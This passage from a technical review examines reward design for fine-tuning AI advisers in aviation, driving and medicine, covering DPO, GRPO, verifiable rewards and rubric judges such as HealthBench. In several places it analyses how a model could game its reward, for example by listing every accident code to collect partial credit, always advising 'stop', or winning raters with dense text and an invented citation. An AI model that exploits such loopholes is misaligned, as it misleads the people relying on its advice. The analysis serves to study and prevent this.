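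The results conflict on urgency, which matters most for safety. DPO raised Llama's F1 score considerably but left Mistral's slightly below its untrained level. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, so a hospital cannot use it to determine how many urgent messages a model would overlook. Savage and colleagues excluded ambiguous messages, which are probably the ones where a nurse or doctor would most want help.

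The rejected answers in this study were wrong exam options for the diagnosis questions and, for the triage tasks, the labels that one physician had not chosen, so they did not come from raters either. The study is good evidence for training on the contrast between right and wrong answers, but weaker evidence for learning from experts' preferences between two partly right answers. The summary scores are the weakest evidence because GPT-4 both wrote the preferred summaries and graded the results.

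### When raters prefer the worse answer

Suppose that 60% of raters in the coach example prefer D to B because D looks more thorough, even though it has a buried instruction and a false citation. The implied reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, in favour of the worse answer. That is close to the margin by which DPO beat fine-tuning in AviationLLM's test.

Training can magnify a gap as small as 0.41. Under the formula for the best solution, DPO multiplies the odds of writing D instead of B by (0.6/0.4)^(1/β). Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues set β to 0.1, which makes the factor 58, so a model that used to write B and D equally often would write D 58 times for every B. With β at 0.5, the highest value that Savage and colleagues tried, the factor is only 2.25. Real training usually stops before it reaches this solution. But if the developer records only the majority's verdict, D wins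 every time and the formula puts no limit on the gap.

GRPO with a reward model also magnifies small differences in reward. If half the answers in a group are like B and half are like D, each answer like D gets an advantage of +1 and each answer like B gets −1, no matter how slightly the reward model prefers D.

The 60% is invented, but research on raters makes it plausible. In *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), clinicians put their own questions to two unnamed models and chose between the replies. They gave a reason for 153 of their choices, citing depth and detail in about a third and accuracy in about a fifth. Preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, against 3,804 for the others. Length no longer significantly predicted preference once the researchers controlled for other features, but the use of bold text still did. The median comparison took 55 seconds, which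 leaves little time to look up a regulation. But one clinician complained of a reference that seemed not to exist, so some raters would catch D. Wu and colleagues warn that clinicians could prefer answers that are persuasive but wrong.

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators took dense text and many references as signs of quality, even when the references were of doubtful value, and that the density hid factual errors. But raters don't always favour length. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025), when two answers were both correct, raters strongly preferred the shorter one, which didn't change its approach partway through. A reward learned from such choices could discourage a model from stopping to reconsider, for example, which brake light a driver means.

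Automated raters can make matters worse by favoring answers that agree with the user. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that language models acting as judges preferred such answers about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. If a driver writes that he would rather finish the trip, these judges may favor an answer that tells him to keep going.

### Better raters and better pairs

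Supporters of preference training can reply that these are faults in the data, which developers can fix. They can start by choosing raters who know the field. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes learning from cases where doctors override a clinical AI system. It notes that earlier methods treat differences between raters as differences in taste. It estimates each rater's competence separately, so an uninformed choice can count for less than an informed one.

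Experts do not always agree, however. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), eight physicians labelled the options in 50 clinical cases as promoting, violating or neutral towards particular values. On average, two physicians gave the same label only 59% of the time, although most disagreements involved the neutral label. The physicians who graded diagnosis answers for Savage and colleagues agreed 97% of the time, but they had an answer key and a much narrower task.

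That contrast supports checking the facts before raters compare answers. A developer could show raters the relevant page of the operator's manual and flag any citation that a search cannot find. If 90% of raters then preferred B, the gap would be 2.2 in B's favour.

Developers can also build pairs of answers that differ only in the point that affects safety. Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues edited their model's own answers, changing only the words that decided whether the answer was medically correct. On SLAKE, a set of questions about medical images, a model trained on pairs with uncontrolled style scored 56.6%. The score rose to 62.1% when both answers followed the short style of the references, and to 63.6% when both kept the model's own style. On a second set, VQA-RAD, the scores in the same order were 57.4%, 61.2% and 58.1%. Matching the style helped on both sets, but the better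 style differed between them. Their full method also restricts the reward to the edited words, and it needs a strong penalty on drift. Without a strong penalty, the quality score for chest X-ray reports fell from 80.7 to 58.4.

For the coach driver, such a pair might consist of answer B and a copy in which "stop at the next safe place" becomes "stop at the next depot". The rest of the two answers is identical, so a model cannot learn to favour the safe version for its length or formality. D needs a different pair, in which both answers contain the same sentences and only the position of the instruction to stop changes.

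Whoever makes these edits must already know which words determine whether the advice is good. This weakens the original argument for using preferences, which was that experts don't have to spell out what makes advice good. An expert who can identify those words, and the manual page that shows which wording is correct, has nearly written a rule that a program could check.

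## Rewards computed from known answers, rules and simulators

Researchers call a reward verifiable when a program, rather than a trained reward model, computes it from a known answer, a rule or a simulator. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis on proving software correct, gives unit tests, answer checkers and theorem provers as examples of these programs. For the coach driver's question, a program could compare each answer with the manual's rule on brake warning lights.

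The first argument for this approach is speed. An accident classifier that trains for 1,000 steps with six answers per step (the main example below) needs about 6,000 scores. A program can compare 6,000 short lists of codes in a moment, while an expert who spent five minutes on each answer would need 500 hours, and another 500 each time the developer changed something and restarted training.

A program also gives the same answer the same score every time, and it is less susceptible to flattery than a person or a judge model. If the score depends only on whether the right code appears, a confident tone, bold text or agreement with a driver who wants to finish his trip does not raise it. Tang, Kan and colleagues (2025) chose rules over human preferences for the driving planner in *Plan-R1* partly for this reason, arguing that preference data are expensive to collect and may introduce new biases.

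The simplest verifiable reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *RLFR* (2025) describes this reward as robust against reward hacking but coarse. An answer with good reasoning and a mistake at the end gets the same 0 as one that is all nonsense, so training ignores its useful parts. Developers who want a finer signal add partial credit, but a model may satisfy each added rule in a way nobody intended.

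### An accident classifier, scored by hand

Ahmadi and colleagues' aviation classifier shows how such a reward works. It assigns accidents codes from ten categories of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). Three are unsafe acts: errors of skill, errors of judgement and knowing violations of the rules. The other seven are conditions behind those acts, such as the pilot's state, the environment, planning and training. An accident often has several codes, and the model has to name all of them.

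The reports came from US investigations of general aviation accidents between 2008 and 2024. Ahmadi and colleagues trained on 100 reports for each category, using GPT-5 to write fictitious reports for three categories that had too few real ones. All the test reports were real. The team trained Llama-3.1 8B with GRPO, without first doing their own supervised fine-tuning. For each report, the model wrote six answers, each containing some reasoning and then a list of codes.

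| Part of the reward | Points |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 2.0 if the codes are exactly the true ones |
| Partial match | 0.1 + 0.9 × the share of true codes found |
| Format | 0.25 if the reasoning and codes are in the right places |
| Invalid codes | −0.25 for each code that does not exist |
| Reasoning | 0, 0.25 or 0.5, from a judge model |

Suppose a report describes a pilot new to an aircraft type who lands in a gusting crosswind, lets the aircraft drift and runs off the runway. The true codes are AE100 (an error of skill), PE100 (the environment) and PT100 (training). One answer lists AE100, PE100 and AE900, which does not exist. It gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.70 for matching two of the three true codes, gets 0.25 for format and loses 0.25 for the made-up code. If the judge model rates the reasoning as passable, the answer gets another 0.25, for a total of 0.95.

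The paper contains two versions of the partial-match rule, which treat extra codes differently. In the equation, any overlap with the true codes earns the points in the table. In the step-by-step listing of the algorithm, an answer earns those points only if it lacks at least one true code. An answer that lists all the true codes plus some wrong ones therefore gets neither the partial points nor the 2 points for an exact match.

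The next table shows six answers to the crosswind report scored both ways, assuming that all six have the right format and passable reasoning, and that a full match counts as an overlap in the equation.

| Codes named | Reward, equation | Advantage | Reward, listing | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three true codes | 3.50 | +2.08 | 2.50 | +2.07 |
| Two true codes | 1.20 | −0.34 | 1.20 | +0.25 |
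| Two true codes and AE900 | 0.95 | −0.61 | 0.95 | −0.11 |
| The three true codes and one wrong one | 1.50 | −0.03 | 0.50 | −0.74 |
| All ten codes | 1.50 | −0.03 | 0.50 | −0.74 |
| One wrong code | 0.50 | −1.08 | 0.50 | −0.74 |

Under the equation, a model can name all ten codes for every report, without reading any, and score higher than an answer that correctly names two causes out of three. The listing closes that loophole, but under it an answer that finds all three causes and adds one wrong one scores no better than an answer that finds none, although an investigator would much rather have the first. The listing also leaves a smaller loophole, because an answer that names nine codes and omits one of the true ones still scores 0.70.

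These details matter most early in training. The untrained model produces exact matches 4% of the time, so about 78% of groups of six answers would contain none, and the partial score would largely determine which answers training reinforced.

Ahmadi and colleagues' results show little sign that the model exploited either loophole. The share of correct codes among those it named in the test rose from 34% to 52%, which would be unlikely if it had learned to list everything. The table compares the model with two general models from 2025 that were not trained on the task.

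| Measure | Llama before | Llama after | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| At least one code right | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Micro F1 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Macro F1 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

With about 100 test reports, the rise in exact matches from 4% to 18% is unlikely to be due to chance. The lead over Gemini is about six reports and could easily be luck.

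Micro F1 pools all the codes, so common categories dominate it. Macro F1 averages the scores for each category, which gives rare ones equal weight. The trained model still scores lower than both general models on macro F1, even though every category had the same number of training reports. One possible reason is that GPT-5 wrote some of the reports for the rarest categories, and these invented accidents may differ from real ones. Also, missing any code lowers the reward by the same amount, whether the code is for a known breach of the rules or a gust of wind.

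The model spent much of its training learning to avoid invalid codes and to put its reasoning in the right place. Early on, the penalty for invalid codes reached 1.4 points per answer, equal to five or six made-up codes. After about 400 of the 1,000 steps, it settled between 0.2 and 0.4, so the model was still inventing roughly one code per answer. It learned where to put its reasoning only after about 420 steps. Fine-tuning on well-formed answers would probably have taught it both sooner, and a lookup could delete any code that isn't on the list. Ahmadi and colleagues did not compare their model with one fine-tuned on the same reports, so the experiment does not show whether this task needed reinforcement learning.

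This reward also depends partly on a judge, which controls at most half a point. But when all six answers name the same codes in the same format, their rewards differ only in the judge's score for the reasoning, and GRPO magnifies even a small difference.

### Copying what a good driver did

A program can check accident codes because someone has already analysed the accident. Advice comes before the event, so the right answer needs another source. One option is to record what skilled drivers did and reward advice that matches it.

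In *Driving with Advice*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (a different team from the one behind ExpressMind) trained a small model that reads images and text to advise self-driving cars. It first learned from questions and answers that a much larger model had written about driving scenes. It then learned to give advice by combining one of five directions (straight, left, right and a lane change to either side) with one of four speeds (keep, accelerate, decelerate and stop), which allows 20 pieces of advice, such as "straight, stop". The reward is 1 if both the direction and the speed match what the expert driver did, and 0 otherwise.

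The advice matched the expert in 76.4% of cases before this training and 97.5% afterwards. A variant whose reward relied on pattern matching reached 89.5%. The resulting driving scored 87.1 out of 100 before training, 88.1 with pattern matching and 91.5 with the strict match.

A reward for agreeing with an expert also rewards copying the expert's mistakes. Tang and colleagues found speeding in more than 10% of the training scenes in nuPlan, a large collection of recorded drives. *Driving with Advice* uses a dataset derived from nuPlan, so it may sometimes reward advice to drive too fast. The strict match also doesn't measure how wrong a mistake is. If the expert stopped, "straight, decelerate" and "straight, accelerate" both get zero.

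### Simulating the consequences

The alternative is to score what would happen if the vehicle followed the plan. Tang and colleagues first trained a planner to imitate human drivers, then used GRPO with this reward:

$$R = \prod_{k} \mathbf{1}_k \cdot \sum_{j} w_j\, r_j$$

Each 1_k is 1 if the plan meets a safety condition, such as avoiding collisions or staying on the drivable part of the road, and 0 if it doesn't. The r_j are scores for comfort, progress and keeping to the speed limit, and the w_j are their weights. Because the first part is a product, one collision reduces the whole reward to zero, however high the other scores are. Breaking the speed limit only lowers the sum, so a plan that speeds can still get a good reward. The designer has to decide which rules are absolute.

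The driving score used in *Driving with Advice* has the same structure. Tian, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAlign-VLA*, give it as

$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

NC stands for causing no collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for keeping enough time before a possible collision, and C for comfort. A plan that causes a crash gets zero. A plan with perfect marks except for a progress score of 0.8 gets 11/12, or about 0.92.

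A checker can also rank failures instead of scoring them all zero. In *SafeGen-LLM*, a program sorts a robot's plans into five categories, from plans it cannot parse to safe plans that reach their goal. A plan with a more severe failure always scores below one with a milder failure, however much progress it made before failing.

Even a well-designed safety reward can become less effective in GRPO. After imitation training, nearly 80% of the groups of plans that Tang and colleagues sampled contained no safety violation, so the plans within each of those groups differed mainly in qualities such as comfort. In one invented group, all four plans are safe and get rewards of 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.96. In a second invented group, one plan crashes and gets 0, and the other three get 0.90.

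| Plan | Standard advantage | Advantage with a fixed divisor of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Most comfortable plan in the safe group | +1.34 | +0.08 |
| Least comfortable plan in the safe group | −1.34 | −0.08 |
| Plan that crashes | −1.73 | −1.69 |
| Each plan that avoids the crash | +0.58 | +0.56 |

With the standard formula, training pushes harder towards a slightly smoother ride than towards a plan that avoids a crash. Since groups without a violation are far more common, most of the training goes towards improving comfort. Tang and colleagues therefore subtract the group's mean as usual but divide by the same constant for every group, so the penalty for a crash stays much larger than the penalty for a jolt. The same change would stop a heavy penalty on dangerous advice from being scaled down, as it is in standard GRPO. *Plan-R1* reports better safety on nuPlan, especially in simulations where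 other vehicles react to the planner.

A reward from a simulator can be no more accurate than the simulator. In Tang and colleagues' training, a frozen copy of the imitation model simulates the other road users. That copy learned from recordings that, they note, rarely include collisions or cars leaving the road. Its predictions are probably weakest in the seconds before a crash, when the reward matters most.

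Adding a safety term to the reward does not always make plans safer. In one test, Wang, Yu and colleagues rewarded their path planner for following the advice it received, then added a penalty for collisions. The score for avoiding collisions went from 97.8 to 97.7. It rose to 98.7 only when they also rewarded smooth driving.

### Traffic rules as formulas

Some rules can be written precisely enough for a program to check without an expert's example. In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network that steers ships, with no language involved, to obey the international rules for preventing collisions at sea. They wrote three of these rules in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about how measurements change over time. The rule for crossing ships is roughly that whenever another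 ship has been on a crossing course for 60 seconds, the controlled ship must turn at least 20 degrees to starboard within the next 75 seconds and be off the collision course within 150.

A program can check any simulated voyage against such a formula and deduct points for a violation. It can also calculate the margin by which the ship kept or broke the rule. Müller and colleagues used that margin to find hard cases. In each round of training, a search program varied the other ship's movements, within the rules, until the controller broke a rule. It then added that encounter to the training set.

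On ordinary test voyages, a controller trained without this search kept the rules 95.7% of the time. That figure is misleading because in about four out of five voyages no ship came close enough for a rule to apply, and a rule that never applies counts as kept. In the remaining voyages, the controller kept the rules 78.3% of the time, compared with at least 89.2% for the controllers trained on the hard cases. On the hard cases themselves, the figures were 35.9% and at least 71.7%.

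A model that gives advice could get a misleadingly high score in the same way. If 95 out of 100 questions have nothing to do with brakes, a model that breaks the brake rule every time it applies still scores 95% for compliance. A developer should count only the questions where the rule applies, and could also use the same kind of search to find wordings of the brake question that lead the model to break the rule.

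The more compliant controllers also reached their destination less often, in 44% to 47% of the ordinary voyages, compared with 75.1% for the controller trained without the search. Müller and colleagues limited their study to two ships because the rules can conflict when there are more. For example, a ship may have to hold its course for a vessel that is overtaking it while giving way to another that is crossing. An operator's manual can also contain conflicting rules, such as that drivers must stop when a warning light comes on and must never stop in a tunnel. If the light comes on in a tunnel, a checker that tests each rule separately would mark down every possible answer.

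Language models can translate ordinary language into such a formula. In *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation*, Ping, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model, with half a billion parameters, to do this for drone instructions. They fine-tuned it first because they expected reinforcement learning alone to be unstable with such strict syntax. They then used GRPO, with programs computing all four parts of the reward. Two parts covered the layout and length of the reasoning, one checked that the formula was valid, and one measured its BLEU overlap with the reference formula.

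The trained model translated 98.0% of 4,000 test instructions exactly, compared with 93.3% for a version fine-tuned without worked reasoning and 45.2% for the original model with only a prompt. Part of the gain came from adding worked reasoning to the fine-tuning examples, so reinforcement learning does not account for all of it. BLEU is also a weak measure of correctness here, because "always" and "eventually" are single symbols in this notation. A formula with the wrong symbol fails the exact-match test but loses little of the training reward, because it still overlaps almost completely with the right formula.

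After translation, a separate planning program looks for a flight path that satisfies the formula. If there is none, the system may relax a deadline or a target, but never a safety constraint such as a no-fly zone. The language model interprets the request and the planner enforces the constraints, which is a sensible division of labour. However, the planner will also carry out a wrongly translated formula, and at 98.0% accuracy, about 80 of the 4,000 test formulas were wrong.

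### A program marks the coach driver's answers

The simplest computed reward for the coach example gives 1 to an answer that tells the driver to stop and 0 to any other.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A: carry on carefully | 0 | −1 |
| B: stop, call, check | 1 | +1 |
| C: ask a professional | 0 | −1 |
| D: stop, buried, false citation | 1 | +1 |

Training now discourages the referral exactly as strongly as it discourages the advice that could kill the passengers, and it encourages D as strongly as B. If a group contained only answers like A and C, the model would learn nothing about which is worse.

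More checks can fix part of this problem. Suppose the program adds 0.5 if the instruction to stop comes in the first sentence and deducts 0.5 for any citation it cannot find in the document store. B then scores 1.5 and D scores 0.5, with advantages of +1.63 and 0. A and C remain tied, each with an advantage of −0.82. The developer could give C some points, but no program can work out how many, because a person first has to decide how much worse it is to drive on than to ask someone.

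The program also has to find the advice in the text. A search for the word "stop" would give full marks to "there is no need to stop". Wang, Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by limiting their adviser to 20 phrases. A developer could also make every answer end with a label, such as STOP or CONTINUE, for the program to check. But the reward would then depend only on the label, not on the text above it that the driver reads.

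Similarly, the model in Tian and colleagues' *SafeAlign-VLA* writes out its reasoning about a scene and produces a path for the car, but the GRPO stage adjusts only the part that produces the path. The model collided in 3.36% of cases on DeepAccident, a test set of dangerous driving scenes, and its written answers were right 84.2% of the time. The collision rate measures how well the car would drive, but shows very little about whether a person could rely on the explanation.

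A fixed rule also relies on facts the driver has not supplied. If his light only indicates a worn brake pad, the checker still rewards "stop". If "stop" is the answer to every training question about a warning light, the model can get the full reward by telling every driver to stop, even one whose light only indicates low washer fluid. The training set also needs questions whose right answer is to keep driving, written by someone who knows the vehicles.

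The driving rewards are also harder to use when a person reads the advice. In a simulator, the car carries out the plan it receives, so the program can follow a piece of advice through to a collision or a safe stop. To score the coach answers by their consequences, a simulator would have to model the driver as well: whether he reads to the end, believes what he reads, and finds a safe place to pull over with 40 people on board. Neither recordings of good driving nor the manual contain that information. Murphy and Saenz also use computed rewards in medicine, for conversations that run over several turns.

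A program can check much of the content of advice, including whether a cited regulation exists, whether a speed or distance is within the permitted limits, and whether the answer contains an instruction prohibited by the manual. A person must judge whether a worried driver would understand the answer and whether the listed checks come in a sensible order for someone standing beside a coach. The developer can write down beforehand what that person should look for.

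## Rewards from written criteria scored by a judge model

An expert writes a rubric by listing what a good answer should and must not contain and giving each item a number of points. A judge model then decides whether an answer matches each item, and the points become the reward.

The case for rubrics is that good advice has many parts, and experts can name most of them even when no single wording is correct. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, place rubrics between checking for the right answer, which is too narrow for most advice, and using a reward learned from preferences, which tends to pick up superficial features such as length. With a rubric, the developer can also see which item an answer failed, whereas a preference-trained reward model gives only a number.

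### The coach answers against a rubric

A coach operator's safety manager might write five criteria for the brake-light question. In the table, we assume that the judge counts C's advice to "ask a professional" as contacting control.

| Criterion | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to stop at the next safe place (+5) | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Says to contact control (+3) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gives immediate checks (+2) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
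| Says the journey can continue (−6) | −6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cites a rule that does not exist (−3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Total | −4 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Reward (total divided by 10, at least 0) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Advantage | −1.31 | +1.31 | −0.53 | +0.53 |

The rubric gives all four answers different scores, whereas the simplest computed reward tied A with C and B with D. But the rubric's lower limit of 0 makes training discourage C, the harmless referral, more strongly. Without the limit, A would score −0.4 and lower the group's average, so C's advantage would be −0.19 instead of −0.53.

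D loses points only for citing an invented rule, because no criterion covers where in the answer the instruction to stop should appear. A judge that sees only the question and the answer may well miss the invented rule, in which case D ties with B and both get an advantage of +0.97. Gunjal and colleagues advise writing criteria that a judge can assess without outside knowledge. Checking a citation requires such knowledge, so a program that searches the document store should do it instead. Some evidence supports combining computed rewards like this one with rubric rewards. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a study in which computed rewards for closed problems and rubric rewards for open questions worked better together than either did alone.

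### HealthBench

OpenAI built HealthBench, a test of medical advice released in 2025, with 262 physicians from 60 countries. Some of its 5,000 conversations are synthetic, and others come from people trying to make models fail. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that the test has 48,562 criteria. About 39% of these concern completeness and 33% accuracy. The rest cover awareness of context, communication and following instructions. Roughly a tenth of the conversations are about recognising emergencies.

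Each conversation has its own criteria, and an answer's score is

$$s = \frac{\sum_i p_i\, m_i}{\sum_{i:\,p_i>0} p_i}$$

Here p_i is the number of points for criterion i, which may be negative, and m_i is 1 if the answer fits the criterion and 0 otherwise. The denominator sums only the positive points. In Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a public implementation of the test, a single answer can score below 0, but the average over all conversations has a lower limit of 0.

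Inspect Evals illustrates the scoring with the example of a woman who has type 2 diabetes, fears needles and asks about starting insulin. An answer earns 5 points for explaining why doctors prescribe insulin, 7 for instructions on safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear and 4 for telling her to consult a professional about doses. It loses 8 for inventing clinical information and 2 for being too technical. An answer that meets all four positive criteria but invents a clinical fact would still score 14 out of 22, or 0.64.

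OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the judge and compared its verdicts with those of physicians on 60,896 examples. The judge's agreement with physicians matched or exceeded the average physician's agreement with colleagues in five of the seven subject areas, and it ranked in the top half of physicians in six. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the judge agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agree with each other. This is good evidence for using the judge to compute averages, but weaker evidence of how often it overlooks a rare dangerous sentence, because most of the criteria describe ordinary merits.

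The choice of judge may also affect the scores. Inspect Evals used a smaller judge model, GPT-4o mini, and scored OpenAI's o3 at 0.51, compared with 0.60 in the original paper. It scored the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo at 0.22, compared with 0.16 in the paper. On a set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, three models had error rates of around 20%, compared with 8% to 12% in the paper. Most of these runs covered only 250 conversations, so the judge may not explain all of the differences.

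Physicians who wrote answers without AI scored 0.13. When they could work from the answers of models released by April 2025, they scored 0.48, while the models alone scored 0.49. The low unaided score probably reflects the criteria as well as the physicians, since the criteria favour completeness and a doctor's brief reply cannot cover them all. Models with high average scores can also still fail, and the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that the models' worst-case performance was about a third lower.

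The newest published scores come from HealthBench Professional, a later test built around clinicians' tasks. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) report that physicians deliberately tried to make models fail in about a third of its examples. Specialists also answered every task, with web access and no time limit, and a version of GPT-5.4 built for clinicians outscored them. The software company Vellum reports on its blog that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4 out of 100 at its launch in September 2026, compared with 60.5 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports scores of 60.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 56.6 for Claude Fable 5.1.

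These scores include an adjustment for length, presumably because a longer answer has more chances to meet criteria. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records a correction on 22 September to Astra's HealthBench values, after a misconfigured evaluation, so the score of 63.4 may be out of date. LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark results, warns against comparing OpenAI's figures with those in Anthropic's own reports.

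### From test to training signal

A judge model that can score test answers can also score the answers a model writes during training, so researchers soon began using HealthBench's criteria as a reward. In one set of experiments, Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others. The test scores measure how well a model handles new conversations from the same source, which is easier than handling new kinds of patients or questions.

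Their larger medical dataset has 20,166 questions, about half of them on diagnosis. GPT-4o used a reference answer to write the criteria for each question, 7.5 on average, and labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using GRPO with 16 answers per question and GPT-4o mini as the judge.

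They compared two ways of turning the criteria into one number. In explicit aggregation, the judge checks each criterion separately and a program computes a weighted average:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j. The weight w_j is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall. Pitfalls are worded positively, as in "avoids misinformation", so an answer earns the 0.9 by avoiding the error. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole list and gives the answer one mark from 1 to 10.

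Implicit aggregation, in which the judge weighs the criteria itself and gives a single score from one to ten, produced the best results overall. It beat a judge given no criteria by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, and by 7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. A fixed list of general criteria used for every question did worse. With explicit aggregation, however, a safety engineer can inspect the weights, whereas nobody can check how the judge weighed the criteria in implicit aggregation.

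The experiment on HealthBench's own conversations shows where the gains came from.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge marks without criteria | 23.9% |
| Judge compares with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Criteria a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

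Giving the judge a reference answer to compare with yields most of the improvement that criteria bring over a judge without them. Criteria written without the reference answer improve on this comparison method by only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance on 1,000 conversations. Criteria that a model wrote with a reference answer worked about as well as those physicians wrote. An organisation that already has good example answers could therefore have a model draft criteria cheaply and ask its experts to correct them.

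Supervised fine-tuning scored lowest, which is evidence against ending training at that stage. But the test rewards the same kind of thoroughness that the rubrics rewarded in training, and in the main experiments GPT-4o mini both supplied the reward and graded the results. The gain on multiple-choice questions is some evidence that the model learned more than how to produce what GPT-4o mini scores highly.

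The pitfall criteria, which matter most for safety, made no measurable difference. The model scored 37.2% with or without them, and 38.8% when the researchers removed the importance labels. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a language model is bad at guessing which errors another model will make. A drop in rare, serious errors might also not show up in an average score.

### Criteria that work for many questions

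Writing criteria for every question is expensive, and no rubric exists for a question a user has just typed. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) looked for criteria that apply more widely. They grouped the HealthBench criteria for health data tasks, such as writing clinical notes, by similarity of meaning. Experts then revised the groups, which left 29 general criteria. Some are broad, such as not inventing clinical information, while others are specific to a format or a treatment.

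A language model rates how relevant each of the 29 criteria is to a new question, and the system keeps those that score above a threshold, an average of 11.5 per question. These choices agreed with the physicians' own criteria 83% of the time. The selection is necessary because one of the criteria, "The answer should provide a combination therapy", would lead to bad advice for many patients.

Two experts checked the groupings over several weeks, whereas HealthBench took 262 physicians 11 months. This comparison understates the effort behind the new method, because its criteria condense the physicians' work. Once the list exists, though, other projects can reuse it with little effort.

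Yang and colleagues trained models with GRPO and tested them against physicians' criteria rather than their own 29 reusable ones. They report that training on the reusable criteria gave results competitive with training on criteria physicians had written for each question, and better than training on criteria a language model had written. For a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, the reusable criteria gave a score of 0.345, compared with 0.321 for the machine-written ones and 0.278 for a single criterion about following instructions. Applying all 29 to every question reduced the score to 0.051.

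The training prompts also contained the selected criteria, so the model could read what the judge would look for. Showing criteria to a model can help even without training. When GPT-5 received them in its prompt, its score for awareness of context rose from 0.23 to 0.50 and its accuracy from 0.64 to 0.69. A second judge, o3, gave nearly the same scores. A developer could try adding criteria to the prompt before paying for reinforcement learning.

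One example shows what the reward changed. A user asked for a standard clinical note about a child with an ear infection. The original model added examination findings that the user had not reported, and scored −0.25. The trained model kept to the reported facts and scored 0.82. It also left out the original model's advice to seek immediate care if symptoms worsened. Omitting the advice was correct here because the user wanted only a reformatted note, but a parent asking for advice would have needed the warning.

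All of these training results come from medicine, apart from the science questions. Among the transport projects described earlier, ExpressMind comes closest to this method, but its developers used the judge's criteria only for testing, not as a reward. Reusable criteria could suit a coach operator, since a criterion such as "the first sentence states the action the manual requires" applies to most warning lights. Someone would still have to test whether a judge can apply that criterion reliably.

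### When merits outweigh a danger

In a weighted sum, points for other merits can offset the deduction for a dangerous statement. Suppose a fifth answer tells the coach driver to stop at the next safe place, call control, make the checks and then finish the journey if the pedal still feels normal. It earns 10 points, loses 6 and scores 0.4. The referral in C does not tell the driver to carry on, which would be dangerous, but it scores only 0.3.

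Longer rubrics make this worse. Suppose the safety manager adds eight minor criteria worth one point each, such as a calm tone and a clear layout. Answer A could meet all eight and, with its 2 points for checks and the deduction of 6, score 4 points. A one-line referral that met none of them would still score 3. Raising the deduction to 10 would have been enough for the original list, but the manager would have to raise it again with every addition.

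A rubric from the medical dataset can also score a dangerous answer above a safe one. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is dangerous. With the weights used in training, an invented answer that applies the formula, shows its working, repeats the patient's data and recommends the full 780 would score 0.45 if the judge accepted its working as complete, and 0.32 if it did not. An answer that gave only the safe dose, with no explanation, would score 0.36.

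Health-SCORE's reward gives every selected criterion the same weight, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. With ten criteria for good qualities and one for harmful advice, an answer that has all ten qualities but also gives harmful advice scores 9/11, or 0.82. A harmless answer that lacks two of the qualities scores only 8/11, or 0.73.

Implicit aggregation might avoid some of these results, because a judge that reads whole answers could give the one with the overdose a very low mark. This depends on the judge, and the developer has no weight to adjust if the judge scores that answer too high.

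### Changing how the criteria combine

A developer can train on one group of criteria at a time instead of adding all the scores together. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) sorted HealthBench's criteria into accuracy, completeness, instruction following, context awareness and communication. They rewarded only one of these groups in each stage of training, to stop the model from making up for poor accuracy with easy gains in completeness.

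They trained four Qwen3 models on 4,000 HealthBench conversations and tested them on the other 1,000, averaging the results over five runs.

| Model size (parameters) | Weighted sum | One group at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.556 | 0.576 |
| 4 billion | 0.690 | 0.716 |
| 8 billion | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| 14 billion | 0.762 | 0.788 |

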